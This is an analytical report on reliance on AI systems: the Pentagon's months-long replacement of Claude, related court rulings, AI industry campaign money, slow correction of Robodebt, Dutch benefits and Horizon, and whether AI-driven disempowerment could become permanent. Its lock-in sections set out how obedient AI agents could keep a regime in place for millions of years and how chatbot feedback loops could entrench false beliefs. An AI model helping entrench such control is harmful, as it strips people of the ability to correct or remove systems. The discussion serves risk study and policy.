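Civilian agencies stopped using Claude quickly. The government's personnel office blocked it the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. But the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

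A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model in place of Claude was simple. But each replacement needed security approval, in an organisation where, Kahn said, even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Staff who had built their workflows around Claude had to rebuild them. They had also learned which of Claude's answers to distrust, and Kahn worried that they would keep looking for the same mistakes while the new model made different ones.

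Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's tools by 10 September and that Maven had moved months earlier. He expected to finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (carried by Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*).

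That was about five weeks after the 180 days ran out. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) says that nobody explained the delay. 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), citing the BBC, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). The replacements were models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and others that anyone can download. Michael said some users preferred them. Neither man gave measurements, and both had reasons to call the change a success, since Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute and Palantir sells software that lets customers switch models.

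Even so, seven months is quick for a change of this size. It probably helped that the order came from the president and that rival companies were eager to take over. Michael himself said it was a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it.

But the Pentagon replaced one AI model with others, so it became no less dependent on AI. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If those people worked 40-hour weeks, the old method took 4,000 hours of work, a thousand times as much. His company sells the new method, so he may be overstating the difference, but even a tenfold difference would make returning to human planners much harder than switching from Claude to ChatGPT.

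The courts had still not settled whether the ban was legal when the Pentagon had almost finished carrying it out. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views, but accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate ban under another law. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it.

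The two courts also saw the supplier's power differently. The California court found that Anthropic cannot change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals judges pointed out that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the military cannot keep using old ones forever, so this limit protects the Pentagon only until it needs an update. On that view, any government that relies on an outside company's models gives the company some continuing influence, whatever the contract allows.

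### AI companies' money in the 2026 midterms

Companies can also protect their products by helping to choose the people who write the rules. Several groups with money from the AI industry prepared to influence the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that may raise unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates), said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wants a single national AI policy instead of separate state laws, and its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up super PACs to support candidates in state elections. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours stronger AI rules.

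These sums date from before the main campaign, so they are not election totals. They also exclude what campaigns spent on advertisements made with AI. A candidate who uses an image generator to save money can still vote to regulate the company that built it.

The donations are good evidence of what the donors want. For example, Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. The donations are much weaker evidence that money changes the rules, because donors often support candidates who already agree with them, and candidates win or lose for many other reasons. To demonstrate influence, researchers would have to find lawmakers who changed their position because of the money. They could still miss the money's most important effect, because a legislator who has seen a colleague attacked may never propose a bill.

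The AI industry has the money to try to keep laws favourable to it, as Kulveit and colleagues expect it to. But its largest companies disagree about regulation and spend some of their money on opposing campaigns. Their disagreement is limited, though, because companies on both sides sell AI to governments and none of them gains if governments use less of it.

### How long correction took

| System | Early warning | When the main harm stopped | What stopped it |
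|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Late 2014, from government lawyers | November 2019 | A test case in the Federal Court |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2017, from a tax office lawyer and the Ombudsman | From October 2019 | A new court ruling, after pressure from journalists and members of parliament |
| Horizon | 2000, from subpostmasters | Prosecutions by about 2015; defence of the system in December 2019 | Organised victims, then the High Court |

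Correction took about five years in Australia, more than two in the Netherlands and at least 15 in Britain. Courts were decisive in all three countries, but they had also helped to keep the Dutch and British systems going. The courts changed course only after other people had done most of the work of finding victims and collecting evidence. In Britain, the subpostmasters first had to find one another, because the Post Office had told many of them that nobody else was having problems.

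Elections had a limited effect. Australia's government won re-election in May 2019 with Robodebt still running. The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, resigned over the benefits scandal in January 2021, but his party came first in the election two months later. A new Australian government set up the Royal Commission into Robodebt in 2022, more than two years after the scheme ended.

All three countries eventually corrected their harmful systems, which supports the view that societies can be expected to do so. None of the systems acted to prevent this, and the institutions that ran them still had to answer to judges, reporters and lawyers. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that heavy reliance on AI would erode the expertise these people need, though his evidence is a simulation built on his own assumptions.

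The victims also knew that something had happened to them, because each had received a demand for money. Most knew the demand was wrong even when they could not prove it. But patients whom the American health score ranked too low got no letter, so they had no reason to join a victims' group or go to court.

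## Whether such a loss could be permanent, and what keeps it reversible

The Post Office defended Horizon for about 20 years before giving up. A harm can ruin lives for decades without being existential, because an existential catastrophe is permanent by definition. Anyone who expects badly aimed ranking and scoring systems to cause one therefore has to explain why people would never manage to correct the problem.

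### Three endings that need separate arguments

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes three permanent outcomes. Evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

| Outcome | What people lose for good | What an argument for it must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Their lives | How the harm reaches everyone, including scattered groups that hardly depend on modern infrastructure |
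| Irreversible collapse | The capacity to sustain a civilisation | Why survivors could never rebuild, even in a different form |
| Permanent disempowerment | Meaningful influence over the future | Why no realistic way of regaining influence remains |

Extinction would be permanent because nobody would be left to recover, but killing everyone is hard. Critch's flash war scenario assumes that a war started by a false alarm would do so, but a real war might kill billions and still leave survivors in remote places. An attack detector that only classifies signals could start such a war, but it would not search for survivors.

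To recover from a collapse, survivors would need to rebuild enough for a viable future, but not today's institutions or technology. Even if a modest trigger brought down a weakened society, as Kasirzadeh imagines, calling the loss permanent would still require showing that the survivors could not start again. A long delay would not prove that, because a society still in ruins after 200 years might recover in the next hundred.

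Disempowerment can happen without a disaster, so a forecast that covers only disasters will omit it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible futures, a catastrophe happens in 100 and leads to a permanent loss in 10 of those. In another 20, people permanently lose their influence while life stays comfortable. The total existential risk is 30 in 1,000, or 3%, and two-thirds of it involves no catastrophe.

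The share of catastrophes that people recover from can also be a misleading measure of safety. Suppose 10 of every 100 catastrophes cause a permanent loss, and a new safeguard prevents 60 of the 100, including 2 of those 10. People would then recover from 32 of the remaining 40. The recovery rate would fall from 90% to 80%, even though the world would be safer, with fewer catastrophes and fewer permanent losses.

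### Whether something has to defend the loss

A nuclear meltdown does not resist the people cleaning it up, and Carlsmith's comparison with one suggests that a permanent loss needs an agent to defend it. If nothing defends a harmful arrangement, people can keep trying to remove it. If they had a 1% chance of succeeding each year, the arrangement would have a 37% chance of lasting a century but only a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000 years. For it to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly chance of removal would have to be about one in 1.4 million.

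History gives some reason to think such a loss could be reversed. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) mentions the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth and the acceptance of slavery as examples of ideas on which a population can converge. These ideas lasted for many centuries, and slavery had rich and violent defenders, but astronomers and abolitionists still overcame both.

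But the calculation assumes that people's chance of success stays at 1%. Suppose it is 20% in the first decade and halves in every decade after that. The chance that they never succeed, however long they keep trying, is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 65%

A loss can be permanent even with nothing defending it, if the difficulty of removing its cause grows fast enough. Lost skills could have this effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation may have the legal right to stop a system, and physical access to it, but no workable way to carry on without it. This gets worse each time someone who remembers the old method retires. People could probably reinvent those methods given time, but a country that needed the system to distribute food might not have enough.

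People might also fail to coordinate. A society can have all the equipment and knowledge it needs to do without the system and still be unable to organise their use, particularly if anyone who stops using the system on their own suffers for it. This failure could last a very long time, but it seems less likely to last forever, because a breakdown of the system would force everyone to stop using it at once, and each new generation could try again.

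Human beneficiaries are the more serious worry. The owners of a profitable system, or a government that uses one to identify its opponents, can plan, adapt and punish people who try to remove it. Keeping AI non-agentic may therefore not rule out a permanent loss, because people can act as the agents who defend the system. But those people die, quarrel and need loyal successors, and no past regime has solved that problem permanently.

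### How AI could preserve an institution

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. AGI here means AI that can do practically all the mental work that people do. The research organisation Forethought dates the paper to October 2022.

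Institutions usually drift because new members understand the founders' aims differently. Digital information need not drift, because computers can keep several copies and correct any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of an error at a given place between checks. The chance that the majority is wrong there is about three in a million with three copies and about one in 100 million with five.

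Even a perfectly preserved constitution can be ambiguous, so Finnveden and colleagues suggested that an institution could also store minds, either AI systems or detailed simulations of human brains, and restart the originals whenever a question of interpretation arose. AI could replace the officials and soldiers who might otherwise rebel. Copies in many places would protect the institution from natural disasters, and if it already dominated the world, it would have no strong rivals.

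The argument is that such a loss could be permanent, not that it will be. It depends on AI that reliably follows the goals it is given, and on an institution or alliance powerful enough to keep everyone else from interfering.

Keeping a regime in place permanently would require agents, human or AI, for most of the work. Ordinary software can copy and check files, but applying old goals to new situations, repairing machines and stopping rebels all require planning and action. People could do those jobs with the help of tools that only detect dissent, and such a regime might last for generations. But it would depend on recruiting loyal people, so it would still be exposed to the usual causes of change. A regime that lasted a million years therefore seems to need AI agents, though they could be entirely obedient and not want power themselves.

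### When a chatbot learns from the people it teaches

Qiu and colleagues describe how a false belief could become entrenched without anyone defending it. Language models learn from what people write, and people then learn from the models' answers. Someone who tells a chatbot an opinion may later hear the chatbot repeat it and mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. The chatbot's developers then collect the strengthened opinion as new data, so the same evidence is counted again and again.

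In their mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking measurements, which contain random errors, and combines them with what the chatbot believes. The chatbot forms its belief from theirs. Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. With 100 users, the loop amplifies itself if

100 × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

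Weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. If the left-hand side equals 1.1, the weight of an old belief grows by 10% each time it passes from people to the chatbot and back. After 50 round trips it has grown about 117-fold, and new measurements barely matter. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group has no chance of settling on the true value above the threshold and is certain to settle on it at or below the threshold.

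Nothing in this loop plans or has a goal. The theorem shows only that the group will miss the exact truth, not by how much. If many people's early errors were independent, they would largely cancel out, and the group might end up almost right but far too confident.

The result also depends on people continuing to trust the chatbot. If they became more sceptical and the left-hand side fell to 0.5, the same equations imply that the weight of old beliefs would halve with each round trip. About seven round trips would undo the 117-fold growth, and new evidence would start to outweigh old beliefs. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, so having many users does not guarantee lock-in. Fact-checking could also counteract the loop, as could models that learn from sources other than people.

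They then ran simulations in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority had no knowledge of its own and only summarised the group's views. The topics came from a Reddit debating forum, and one was whether people would remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring sooner. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on that question averaged near 0.5 at the start and ended close together at around 0.9. Opinions on the other three topics also converged near one end of the scale.

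That is not quite what the mathematical model would predict, since averaging views centred on 0.5 should give something close to 0.5. Bias in GPT-4.1-Nano may have pushed the group to one side. Real people can also check a claim or ask a friend, but the researchers instructed the simulated people to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT's models on an independent website. They arranged about 5.4 million concepts from the chats in a tree, from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts usually were. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

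Over the year, the variety of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward each of the three times the website switched to a newer version of a model, as expected from the feedback loop if each version had learned from more recent human data. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety also pointed to a drop after updates, but only two of the drops were clearly larger than chance would explain.

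Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops happened. People might ask a new version more questions about certain tasks because it is better at them. The data also record what people typed, which is a poor guide to what they believe, and a narrower range of topics doesn't mean anyone has accepted something false. The model is a good reason to run experiments on real users, but the evidence for lasting false beliefs is weak so far.

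### Fallbacks, suppliers and audits

The best way to keep a loss reversible depends on what would make it permanent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) matches measures to types of risk. It lists non-agentic AI among the measures for risks that come from AI itself, while its suggestions for structural risks include regulation that protects the constraints and dependencies that prevent harm. People who think permanence requires an AI agent will put most of their effort into measures like non-agentic AI, but these would do nothing about lost skills or people who benefit from the loss.

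*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which treats gradual disempowerment as a serious concern, recommends that institutions retain human expertise and test their procedures for working without AI. A fallback is of little use if it relies on the same power supply, network or software company as the system it replaces. Tests should reveal these shared dependencies, and they also keep people in practice. For example, a hospital could schedule some colonoscopies without its AI detector, which would also let it compare the two methods. If the detector helps, though, the patients examined without it get worse care.

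The evidence for fallbacks is encouraging but limited to small cases. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss of skill after using a detector, but they had all trained without one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that, without further assumptions about what would survive, exercises and local incidents reveal little about civilisation-scale recovery.

Financial regulators worry about dependence on too few suppliers, and Drexler wanted independent AI systems to check one another. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude is good evidence that having several suppliers makes it easier to leave one. Having several suppliers gives less protection against mistakes that their models share, such as those caused by a flaw in common training data. Several chatbots that all learned from the same public could likewise keep Qiu's loop going.

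Audits appeal most to people who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expect societies to correct harmful systems. The audit of the American health score clearly succeeded, as outsiders with access to the records found a fault that doctors had missed. But an audit only helps if someone is willing to act on it. Robodebt's critics had explained the error in its arithmetic years before the government stopped the scheme, so another report might have changed nothing.

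### Expiry dates and the EU AI Act

An expiry date would make removal the default, so anyone who wanted to keep a system would have to argue for it. This responds to the worry that people hand over control through many small decisions that nobody revisits. An expiry date works only if the system stops when nobody acts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, contains a much weaker kind of expiry. It gives the European Commission certain powers for five years, then renews them for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the first period ends.

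Strict deadlines have a different problem, which is that politicians can move them. The AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing them took effect six days earlier. According to the National Law Review, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The European Union said compliance was harder than expected because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

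The duties include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard an output or stop the system. People who trust societies to correct mistakes tend to favour this kind of ordinary legal control. The duties have not started, so nobody yet knows whether it works. Being able to stop a system will also be of little use in an office that has dismissed everyone who could do the work without it.

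Systems that rank online feeds fall mainly under the EU's Digital Services Act. For AI built into the largest online platforms, regulators are to start with the risk assessments and independent audits that the act already requires.

The AI Act is weakest on entrenched systems because it exempts high-risk systems already in use when its duties start, unless their design changes significantly. A bank that introduced a credit scorer in November 2027 could keep it exempt indefinitely by leaving the design alone, which gives the bank a reason not to improve it. But systems intended for public authorities, whose users often cannot go elsewhere, must comply by 2 August 2030, however old they are.
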